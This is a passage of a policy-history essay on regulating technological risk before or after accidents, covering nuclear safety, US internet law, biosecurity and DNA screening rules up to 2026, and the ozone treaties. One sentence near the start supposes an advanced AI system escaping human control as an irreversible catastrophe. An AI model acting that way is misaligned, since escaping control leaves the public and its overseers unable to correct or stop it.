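The earlier precautions are also a large part of why Three Mile Island was only a warning. Its reactor held 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, and fewer than 20 curies escaped, largely because a containment building surrounded it. Chernobyl had no comparable structure to hold the radiation in. Luck may also have helped at Three Mile Island, as critics argued at the time.

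Regulators could have learned about the danger of a stuck valve before Three Mile Island, from incidents at other plants. People who would wait for an accident before acting are partly right that regulators who have never seen one will prepare for the wrong kind. The AEC and the industry had worried mainly about a large pipe breaking, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small valve. But in September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time. Other plants had had similar faults, and nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. The office that the NRC set up after Three Mile Island could have done so if it had existed two years earlier.

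Waiting is most dangerous when the first accident might be irreversible. Suppose one in ten serious accidents with some technology would be irreversible. If officials do nothing until the first accident, there is a 10% chance that it will be too late to recover. Making accidents half as frequent would double the average wait but leave that 10% unchanged. Only precautions that make accidents less severe can reduce it, and they have to be in place before the first accident. With nuclear power, other countries could learn even from Chernobyl, but they might not get that chance if an engineered pathogen spread worldwide or an advanced AI system escaped human control.

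Strict rules adopted before an accident can be expensive, rest on poor guesses, and keep people dependent on something more harmful, as limits on nuclear power have sometimes kept them dependent on coal. The case for acting early is strongest for rules that limit the damage from an accident or make companies report near misses, because they are useful even if regulators have guessed wrongly about how an accident will start. Officials who cannot pass such rules can still draft them, so that a proposal is ready if an accident makes voters pay attention.

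## Regulating while few voters are watching: the early internet and biosecurity

Congress set up reactor licensing in the 1950s while few voters were paying attention. Congress and federal agencies later regulated computer networks and genetic engineering, also before most people understood either. Early internet law shows how legislators handle a technical subject that voters do not follow, although it was not meant to prevent catastrophes.

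### Why quiet issues favour insiders

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed the idea of quiet politics in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, he found that managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. Managers cared a great deal about takeover law, which hardly mattered to voters.

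Politicians adjust their positions to match voters' views on issues voters care about, but when voters are indifferent, a legislator can support almost any rule without losing votes, even a strict one that nobody has asked for. The legislator still has to know what the rule should say, and the people who know most about the subject usually work for the companies the rule would affect. Culpepper argues that managers win disputes that get little public attention because they have lobbyists and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise.

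Governments often hand such subjects to a committee. In 1997 the Netherlands asked a group chaired by a former chief executive to write a voluntary code for how companies should be run. The group included representatives of companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, but not of trade unions. Dutch companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of finance treat this as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers kept what they most wanted, their defences against hostile takeovers.

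Business does not always benefit when voters pay little attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) discusses research showing that strong Danish unions also do well in private negotiations. He adds that expert committees lean towards business except when businesses disagree. Scientists could presumably gain the same advantage on a subject that only they understand.

The advantage shrinks when the public starts to care, as happened with the rules for accounting firms after the energy company Enron collapsed. Mark Smith's research, described in an American Affairs article, supports this. He studied well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a leading business lobby, had taken a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Culpepper sees news coverage as the main way to get the public's attention, which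 is hard to do for a subject that reporters find dull.

### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson offered another way to predict how a rule will fare, which is to ask whether its costs and benefits each fall on a small group or are spread across many people. The examples in this table come from Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

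| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

Most catastrophic-risk rules belong in the top right-hand cell. A few reactor builders or laboratories pay for the precautions, while the benefit is spread across everyone who might have been harmed. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, explains why theorists expected such rules to fail. Each citizen gains only a little from clean air, so few will organise to demand it, while the few companies that would have to pay have much more at stake.

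Wilson knew that governments pass such rules anyway. He thought the rules usually need an entrepreneur, someone inside or outside government who makes a neglected problem vivid to the public, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. This attracts publicity, so an official who wants to avoid it has to change who benefits instead, either by giving the companies something in return, as Senator Clinton Anderson did with reactor insurance, or by finding companies that would gain from the rule.

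The table is harder to use when nobody knows who will bear a law's costs. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book, reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that this is common. It is certainly common with a new technology. In 1986 no one could have known which companies would gain from a law on electronic mail, because most of those companies did not exist.

Wilson also rejected the theory that industry always controls its regulators. He thought officials often cared more about avoiding a catastrophe, and that each agency had its own idea of what counted as one. An official at the Food and Drug Administration fears approving a drug that causes birth defects more than delaying a drug that might have saved lives. DeLong notes the book's finding that an agency's early history can affect its conduct years later. People who write the first rules for a danger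 may therefore also decide which form of it officials will worry about.

### Computer crime and electronic mail in 1986

Ronald Reagan signed two laws on computers in October 1986. One of them, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, made it a federal crime to break into government computers, bank computers and some others. The Justice Department and businesses had asked for a stronger law than the one Congress passed in 1984. The public knew about hackers mainly from the news and from *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war from his bedroom. A House subcommittee showed part of the film at a hearing.

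The law soon proved useful. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Prosecutors could charge him because Congress had passed the law before this first large attack of its kind. The law is still in force, and Congress has widened it several times. Since 1996 it has covered practically every computer connected to the internet.

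The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, signed the same month, extended the limits on wiretapping to email and mobile phones. Telephone and computer companies wanted it so they could assure customers that their messages were private, and civil liberties groups supported them. Voters can't have pressed for it, because few had ever used email. According to the Census Bureau, about 8% of American households had a computer in 1984.

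The act protected people in ways that suited the technology and businesses of 1986. It made listening to mobile phone calls a crime, which helped the new mobile phone industry sell its service, although anyone with the right radio could still hear the calls. It did not protect cordless phones' radio signals until Congress amended it in 1994. Police needed a warrant to read messages a company had stored for 180 days or less, but could get older ones more easily. This rule seemed reasonable when storage was expensive and companies soon deleted old mail. Once people kept years of messages on companies' servers, it left most of their mail with the weaker protection.

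### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was the work of the security agencies. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to scramble telephone calls so that eavesdroppers could not understand them. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and police with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the NSA wanted this access because they expected private encryption to make wiretaps useless.

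The administration adopted the chip as a voluntary standard for government equipment, without asking Congress for a law, and hoped that large government orders would lead everyone else to buy it. Computer companies and civil liberties groups objected, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition by email. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of respondents opposed the chip after interviewers told them about it. Most of them had probably never considered the subject, so their answers reflect a reaction to the idea of the government holding keys more than a settled opinion.

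That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while bypassing the part that gave the police access. Few people bought the phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996. Publicity was one reason, but foreign customers also had little use for a phone that the American government could tap, and free encryption software was already available.

The FBI did better with a request that drew less attention. In October 1994 Congress passed a law that made telephone companies design their networks so that police could tap them. The law exempted internet services and authorised $500 million to pay the companies for changes to existing equipment. These payments gave the companies less reason to fight, as insurance had done for the nuclear industry.

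### Indecency and Section 230

One part of the next internet law drew much more public attention than the other. In 1995 Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed making it a crime to send indecent material to children online. He collected printed examples of internet pornography in a blue binder and showed them to other senators. Religious conservative groups supported him, and the Senate approved his proposal by 84 votes to 16. Voters were easy to alarm about pornography, but they knew little about the internet itself. Pew reports that 42% of American adults in 1995 had never heard of it.

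Two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, worried instead that the law discouraged online services from removing offensive messages. A New York court had just ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive messages and so had acted like a publisher. Cox and Wyden proposed that the law should not treat online services as the publisher of what their users post, and should leave them free to remove what they find objectionable. Online companies supported the idea, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4.

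Congress put both proposals into the Communications Decency Act, part of a much larger telecommunications law that Clinton signed in February 1996. Many websites turned their pages black to protest the indecency rules. The Supreme Court struck down the main rules in 1997 because they also restricted what adults could say to each other. Cox and Wyden's proposal, known as Section 230, survived. That year a federal appeals court interpreted it to protect companies even when they had been told a message was false, and Section 230 became the legal basis for social media.

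### The 1998 copyright act

Film, music and software companies wanted stronger copyright law because digital copies are cheap and perfect. The Clinton administration proposed it in 1995, but libraries, telephone companies and electronics makers resisted. American officials then pressed for similar rules in two international treaties. After countries adopted the treaties in 1996, the officials returned to Congress and argued that the United States had to implement them.

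The resulting Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 was largely a bargain among organised groups. Copyright owners got a ban on breaking the digital locks on films and software, which in many cases applies even when the purpose of the copying is legal. Internet companies got protection from lawsuits over their users' copying, provided they removed material when a copyright owner complained. Libraries got a review every three years of exemptions from the ban. The Senate passed its version 99 to 0. The legal scholar Jessica Litman has criticised this way of writing copyright law because the public has no representative in the negotiations.

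In Wilson's terms, this was interest-group politics, since organised groups were on both sides. The main parts of the bargain have lasted, probably because each powerful group had something to lose by reopening it. People who wanted to repair their own equipment or copy a film they had bought took no part in the negotiations, and the ban on breaking digital locks has caused them trouble ever since.

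### How SOPA became a public fight

In 2011 the copyright owners again sought stronger laws. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films and counterfeit goods. As first written, the bills would have let the government get court orders requiring American internet providers to block these sites, search engines to stop linking to them, and payment companies to stop serving them. The film and music industries and the Chamber of Commerce supported the bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA unanimously in May 2011.

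This time the bills' opponents could talk directly to the public. Large internet companies feared the cost of policing links, and engineers warned that blocking sites would weaken the network's security. On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles for a day with a message about the bills. Reddit and thousands of smaller sites also closed in protest, and Google gathered about seven million signatures. Within a day, thirteen more senators, including several who had sponsored PIPA, declared their opposition to it. Two days after the protest, the leaders of both chambers shelved the bills, and neither came to a vote.

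The protest was only part of the cause. The bills' sponsors had already promised to reconsider or drop the site-blocking provisions, and the White House had criticised them the weekend before. In a Pew survey taken that week, only about 7% of Americans, though 23% of those under 30, named the piracy bills as the story they had followed most closely. Pressure from a fairly small share of voters was enough because callers to Congress overwhelmingly opposed the bills and almost no voter would punish a legislator for dropping them.

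Businesses had also split over the bills. Culpepper argues that media companies become important in forming opinion when business is divided, and here some of the largest internet companies could reach the public through their own sites. If film studios and internet companies had agreed, as they more or less had in 1998, few people would have heard of the bills. An official trying to regulate a technical danger should expect an industry with a billion users to be able to publicize its objections in the same way.

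### Asilomar and the first rules for genetic engineering

Biosecurity began with scientists regulating themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. No accident had happened and few voters had heard of the technique, but in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause some experiments until they understood the risks better.

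About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the safety precautions matched the estimated danger, and that some experiments should wait. Several lawyers at the meeting told them that a laboratory could be sued for injuries, which seems to have made some participants more cautious. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda.

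In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. The guidelines needed no new law because NIH made them a condition of its grants, so they did not bind a company that used its own money. NIH both paid for the research and wrote its safety rules, an arrangement that resembled the Atomic Energy Commission's.

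The public first took notice in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for this work. Some Harvard scientists opposed it and took their concerns to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. The city council held a crowded public hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci questioned eminent biologists about what might escape, and in July the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments.

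The council then appointed a review board of local residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, though many researchers had expected its members to be frightened or confused. The council passed a law to that effect the next month. The law applied to everyone in the city, so a noisy debate among people with no scientific training had led to regulation of private companies, which the scientists' own rules did not cover.

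### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress tried to close the same gap nationally. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a commission that would regulate recombinant DNA research wherever it took place. Representative Paul Rogers sponsored a milder bill in the House. At first, officials and many scientists accepted that some law was coming, and the drug industry was willing to tolerate uniform rules.

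Biologists then organised against the bills, with the American Society for Microbiology especially active. Scientists told legislators that new evidence suggested the danger was smaller than they had thought at Asilomar. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn, and none of the others passed. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Companies mostly said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily.

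The scientists were probably right that the experiments that worried Cambridge posed little danger, since nobody has linked an epidemic to them. But the same people had raised the alarm, written the rules, judged the new evidence and lobbied against a law. Legislators had no comparable source of advice, which gave scientists the advantage that Culpepper describes among managers. Kennedy's commission might have been excessive for recombinant DNA, but without a statute, the government had no general authority over riskier private research that might come later.

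### The select agent rules

The next rules followed scares about terrorism and were aimed at people who might use dangerous germs and toxins deliberately. In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail order. Having the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. That year a religious sect also released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. In 1996 Congress passed an antiterrorism law that required the health department to list dangerous biological agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories, but laboratories that already had such agents could keep them without telling anyone.

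Letters containing anthrax spores, posted to politicians and news organisations in the autumn of 2001, killed five people. A law passed in 2002 made laboratories register any dangerous pathogens and toxins they held that were on a government list, and required the FBI to check the people who handled them. The House approved it by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to none. Specialists had been warning about possession of these agents for years, so a proposal was ready when the attack opened what Kingdon would call a policy window.

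The lists remain the strictest part of American biosecurity law because Congress wrote them into statute and they bind private laboratories too. The background checks reflect the lists' origin and are designed to keep out strangers with bad intentions, but the FBI concluded that the anthrax probably came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who was authorised to work with it. The lists also cover little of the research that changes what an organism can do.

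### Virus research from 2014 to 2026

Research of that kind became controversial in 2011, when two teams altered a flu virus to study how it might spread. The argument was mostly among scientists. In October 2014, after safety lapses at several federal laboratories had made the news, the Obama administration paused new funding for certain work on influenza and two other viral diseases. Scientists usually call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities. Few voters noticed the pause, which affected about twenty projects at first, or NIH's decision to lift it in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals before funding them.

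COVID-19 made this obscure subject partisan. Republicans in particular argued that the pandemic might have begun with a laboratory accident in China and attacked NIH for funding research there. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on dangerous research, to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered agencies to write a stricter policy.

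The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), is dated July 20, 2026, and bans federal funding for what it classes as dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might fall into that class must be reviewed by a single independent body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days and report publicly each year. Institutions must certify their applications under penalty of law. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy classifies research by its possible consequences, whereas earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens.

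Agencies had 180 days, until January 2027, to explain how they would apply the policy. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they do and the review body exists. Microbiologists have had much less influence than they had in 1977. Their professional society objected that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the ban as fulfilling a pledge to the American public. Culpepper notes that when populist politicians attack experts as part of an elite, insiders lose the deference they rely on in quiet politics.

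The policy still has the limit that Kennedy and Rogers wanted to remove. It governs institutions that take federal money and only encourages others to adopt similar procedures. In the policy, the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law.

### DNA screening in 2026

Scientists can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening means the supplier checks the order for dangerous sequences and verifies the customer's identity. The US government began with voluntary guidance in 2010, and industry then wrote its own standards, which it updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

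President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made screening compulsory for some buyers. In April 2024 the White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which it said would help manage the risks of AI in biology. Researchers with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The government thus made a biosecurity rule that few voters had heard of part of its policy on AI, a more prominent subject.

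Trump's order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They did so on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new policy as stronger in several ways. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening systems. The rules also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, and an entire institution can lose its funding if one of its researchers breaks them.

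The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it applies only to recipients of federal money for life sciences research. A supplier whose customers are all private can ignore it. A later president could also replace it, as Trump did with Biden's framework. NIST can do the testing only if it has the money.

The larger American suppliers want Congress to go further. Suppose screening adds $3 to the cost of a $100 order. A supplier that screens must raise its price or accept a smaller profit, and customers who care only about price can go to a rival that does not screen. If a law made every supplier screen, companies that already do so would no longer be at a disadvantage. This moves the rule part of the way from the top right-hand cell of Wilson's table to the top left, because an organised group now stands to benefit too.

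Bills with sponsors from both parties were before the House and the Senate in late 2026. One proposal, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by everyone selling to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June 2026 life scientists, security experts and former White House officials asked for a mandatory rule in an open letter, published as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

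Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits this momentum to national security concerns shared by both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies a rule covers come to control it. Established suppliers could press for requirements that small competitors can't afford, and companies that sell screening software would gain customers from any mandate. This risk is a reason to have NIST write the tests, but not to reject the companies' help, because without them only the rule's diffuse beneficiaries would support it.

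### Whether quiet rules survive once the public notices

Officials acted early on the internet and biology, and the people who wrote the rules protected what they knew and valued. Copyright owners protected films, and internet companies protected themselves from lawsuits. At Asilomar, biologists protected the public from accidents and preserved their own freedom to continue most experiments. The rules most often omitted groups without representatives, such as people who buy digital goods, and dangers outside the writers' own field, such as those from privately funded laboratories.

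Many of these rules later attracted a lot of attention, but the statutes largely survived. In 2020 both Trump and Biden called for repealing Section 230, but for different reasons. Many Democrats wanted companies to remove more harmful posts, while many Republicans wanted them to remove fewer conservative ones. Congress had agreed only on a narrow exception, passed in 2018, for sites that promote prostitution or sex trafficking.

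Reformers have found the other internet laws nearly as hard to change. In 2013, more than 114,000 people signed a petition after a ruling under the 1998 copyright act made it illegal to unlock a new mobile phone without the carrier's permission. Congress restored the right to unlock phones the next year but kept the general ban on breaking digital locks. The programmer Aaron Swartz died by suicide in 2013 while facing charges under the 1986 computer crime law for downloading academic articles. Despite widespread anger, Congress did not pass a bill to narrow the law. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. In 2016, the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for old emails, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

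None of this means that the public had come to approve of these laws. Approval depends partly on how a law affects people once it is in force. Repealing a statute takes both chambers and usually the president, and any group that benefits from the statute has several chances to block repeal. Bad provisions therefore last along with good ones. The 180-day rule for email, for example, outlived its original justification by decades.

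Rules that officials made without Congress have been much less secure. The Clipper chip lasted about three years, the funding pause lasted a little over three, and Trump's order stopped the 2024 research policy before it took effect. The 2024 screening framework is the most worrying case, because public anger over a separate issue, virus research, undid it. The order that stopped the research policy also withdrew the screening rules, even though Trump's administration supported screening and later made the requirements stricter. For 18 months, nobody knew which federal rules suppliers would have to follow.

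The 1976 NIH guidelines are an exception. They had no statute behind them, yet they survived the uproar in Cambridge, and NIH was still applying an amended version in 2025. The scientists who had to follow them helped write them and feared that Congress would impose something worse, so they had good reason to keep them. Cambridge residents had also examined the guidelines before any accident and decided they could accept them. Many biotechnology companies later settled there, and some valued having clear rules that the city had already debated. An official who regulates quietly could arrange a similar examination on purpose by asking a panel of residents to question the experts while the rules are still easy to change.

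## The ozone agreements: what the public wanted and what officials added

The public had little to do with the first rules for computer networks and genetic engineering, but both the public and officials shaped the rules that protect the ozone layer. American shoppers acted before their government did, and officials later negotiated an international treaty when the public was paying much less attention.

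Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that barely react with anything at ground level, which made them useful in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it emerges from the reactions unchanged. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At the time, nobody had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs.

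### Shoppers gave up spray cans before the ban

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC spray cans. *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), in the Environmental Law Reporter, reports that the group cited growing evidence of harm and that a Harvard scientist predicted the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years. The press covered the story widely. Aerosols produced about 60% of American CFC emissions. Worried consumers could buy a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray instead.

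The chemical industry asked for more time. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to withdraw them if studies showed that they harmed ozone. A witness repeated that pledge at a hearing in April 1975, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975). Some companies that sold spray cans did not wait for the studies. SC Johnson, which makes household products, says it removed CFCs from its aerosols worldwide in 1975.

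Federal agencies moved towards a ban after the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory in 1976. They ordered the phase-out in March 1978, and it began that October. According to the Environmental Protection Agency press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), fluorocarbon emissions from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about 41%. The agencies had also ordered warning labels, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission said would encourage people to cut back voluntarily. But the labels on foods, drugs and cosmetics were compulsory only for goods shipped after October 1977, so they cannot explain much of the fall.

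Part of the fall in emissions also came from manufacturers rather than shoppers, because some manufacturers put a different gas in the same can. They had their own reasons to switch, since the usual replacements were cheaper and a ban looked likely. Still, buying a different deodorant is better evidence of concern than an answer to a pollster, which may not reflect a real opinion.

In this case public demand came before regulation, although scientists and campaigners had created the demand. Officials added a ban, which reached people who had not changed their habits. It cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by more than 90%, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). Congress also went beyond what shoppers had asked for when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 and told EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to endanger health by damaging the ozone layer.

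### The years when few people were paying attention

Public interest faded after the ban. Many people seem to have assumed that getting rid of the spray cans had solved the problem. The remaining CFCs were used in refrigerators and car air conditioners and to clean electronic parts, where shoppers had no easy alternative. Scientists' estimates of future ozone loss also fell in the early 1980s. EPA had suggested limits on these other uses in 1980 but did not pursue them under Ronald Reagan, and DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses had offset most of the cut in aerosols.

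Diplomats and scientists kept working, and in March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. In 1984 NRDC sued EPA for failing to carry out the 1977 amendment, and a settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate further. Campaigners could thus use a law that Congress had passed when voters cared about ozone to force a decision after that concern had faded.

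### The disputed role of the ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted such a large loss. Satellite pictures soon made the "ozone hole" famous, but this focusing event did not necessarily produce the treaty.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed. He told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks. Some suspected chlorine, but others thought winds or the solar cycle might explain it. Negotiators therefore relied on forecasts of slow, worldwide ozone loss. Aircraft measurements that strongly implicated chlorine became public only after governments had signed the treaty.

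The political scientist Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), gave the hole a larger role. She argued that it affected negotiators even if they left it out of their calculations, because it made a sudden disaster easier to imagine and caution easier to defend. The timing fits her view, since governments that refused any limits in March 1985 accepted large cuts in September 1987. But in between, an international scientific assessment also appeared, EPA came under a legal deadline, and American industry changed its position. The hole probably helped the officials who already wanted a treaty, but it cannot have been the proof that persuaded the rest, because no such proof existed yet.

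### The fight inside the Reagan administration

By late 1986 American negotiators were asking for far more than the public had ever demanded. They wanted an early freeze on emissions, then cuts of up to 95%, according to a memorandum held by the Reagan Library (2024). Several cabinet agencies then asked the White House's Domestic Policy Council, chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, to review the American position.

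The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describe two years of argument within the administration, although Benedick later presented American leadership as vital to the treaty. The State Department and EPA wanted a strong treaty, while officials elsewhere doubted the science or disliked the regulation. The Domestic Policy Council met on May 20, 1987, without settling the matter. On June 9, Benedick (1987) wrote of "deep agency divisions" in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* and advised his superiors to keep pressing for a strong agreement.

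The public mattered at one point in this fight. In late May newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to regulation. Hodel said they had misrepresented him, but people ridiculed the idea, and on June 5 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek a strong treaty. Few voters had been thinking about CFCs, but the reaction suggests they had a latent opinion that opponents of the treaty could ignore only while the argument stayed private.

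Reagan sided with the State Department and EPA that month. His EPA administrator, Lee Thomas, told TIME that the president supported environmental issues, especially once it was clear that businesses backed the treaty and alternatives had a market.

On September 16, 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*).

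There was still no sign of strong public demand. Ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth in an American poll taken in December 1987 and January 1988, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, which concludes that public opinion was not an important factor. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a low ranking shows low salience, not opposition or indifference to the treaty. Senators who voted for the treaty had no reason to fear voters and, by then, little reason to fear industry.

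### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986 an alliance of American companies that made or used CFCs said it would accept international limits on the growth of production. DuPont also supported limits, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. It had largely abandoned its research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely. The threat of regulation therefore led to the substitutes more than the other way around.

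American companies also had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty. They had already lost the aerosol market, and EPA might soon restrict their other products while European competitors carried on. Similarly, Militello (2019) argues in *The Battle of Montreal* that the treaty was a way for the US government to impose on other countries a level of protection it already enforced at home.

DuPont was still not ready to give up CFCs. In early March 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old pledge, and its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. The Senate approved the treaty on March 14. The next day, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

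Judging by the dates, the new science most likely triggered this last step, but it is harder to say why DuPont responded so quickly. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company saw a chance to profit from replacements that would sell for more than CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so keeping its promise was not very expensive.

### Europe as a partial test

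European governments provide a rough test of whether regulation requires public demand at home, because most of their publics cared less about ozone than Americans did in the 1970s. If such demand were necessary, governments whose voters were unconcerned should have refused to regulate.

*Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion*, an article published at the time by Resources for the Future, noted that some European nations had followed the American ban but that most countries had not tried to. Sweden and Norway restricted CFC aerosols. In 1980, the European Community agreed only to cut aerosol use by 30% and to cap its CFC production capacity well above actual output.

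Later events do not fit this pattern as well. In 1987 the European Community accepted a 50% cut, although most Europeans were still paying little attention. West Germany, which had an active Green party and a more worried public, pushed its partners to go further, while Britain and France resisted. The Community also faced pressure from abroad, including bills in Congress that would have restricted imports from countries without similar controls. The treaty did not require demand from European voters, but their indifference probably made it weaker than the American proposal.

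The comparison is flawed because Britain and France also had large chemical companies that exported CFCs, so their governments might have resisted limits even if voters had cared. Europeans also weren't generally less willing to protect the environment. Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but has been more willing to limit greenhouse gases.

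Britain then changed sides. In September 1988 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist, told the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, that human activity might be upsetting the atmosphere, and gave the ozone hole as an example. The following March she hosted a conference of more than 100 countries on saving the ozone layer. Just before it opened, the Community agreed to stop using CFCs by the end of the century, and President George H. W. Bush called for the same the next day. In 1990 the treaty's members met in London and made this binding.

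British shoppers had begun to turn away from CFC sprays before Thatcher acted, although she is often cited as a leader who moved ahead of the public. The campaign group Friends of the Earth had been urging people to avoid the sprays, and in early 1988 Britain's main aerosol makers promised to stop using CFCs by the end of 1989. British scientists had also strengthened their warnings. Thatcher followed the shoppers and scientists on spray cans, but she also committed a reluctant government to a complete phase-out of CFCs and gave the subject more prominence than any campaigner could have.

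### Which explanation holds up best

Public concern explains the American aerosol ban well but the treaty poorly. It helped the treaty indirectly, by leading to the 1977 amendment and making American industry want its foreign rivals to face the same rules. The science was necessary but not sufficient. British researchers had discovered the ozone hole, and British ministers read the same assessments as the Americans, yet the two governments drew opposite conclusions.

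Cheap substitutes cannot explain the difference either, because the easiest cuts were in Europe. Europeans still used CFCs heavily in spray cans, for which cheap alternatives had existed for a decade. Americans had already made those cuts and were asking for harder ones. Substitutes better explain why governments could tighten the treaty so quickly after 1987.

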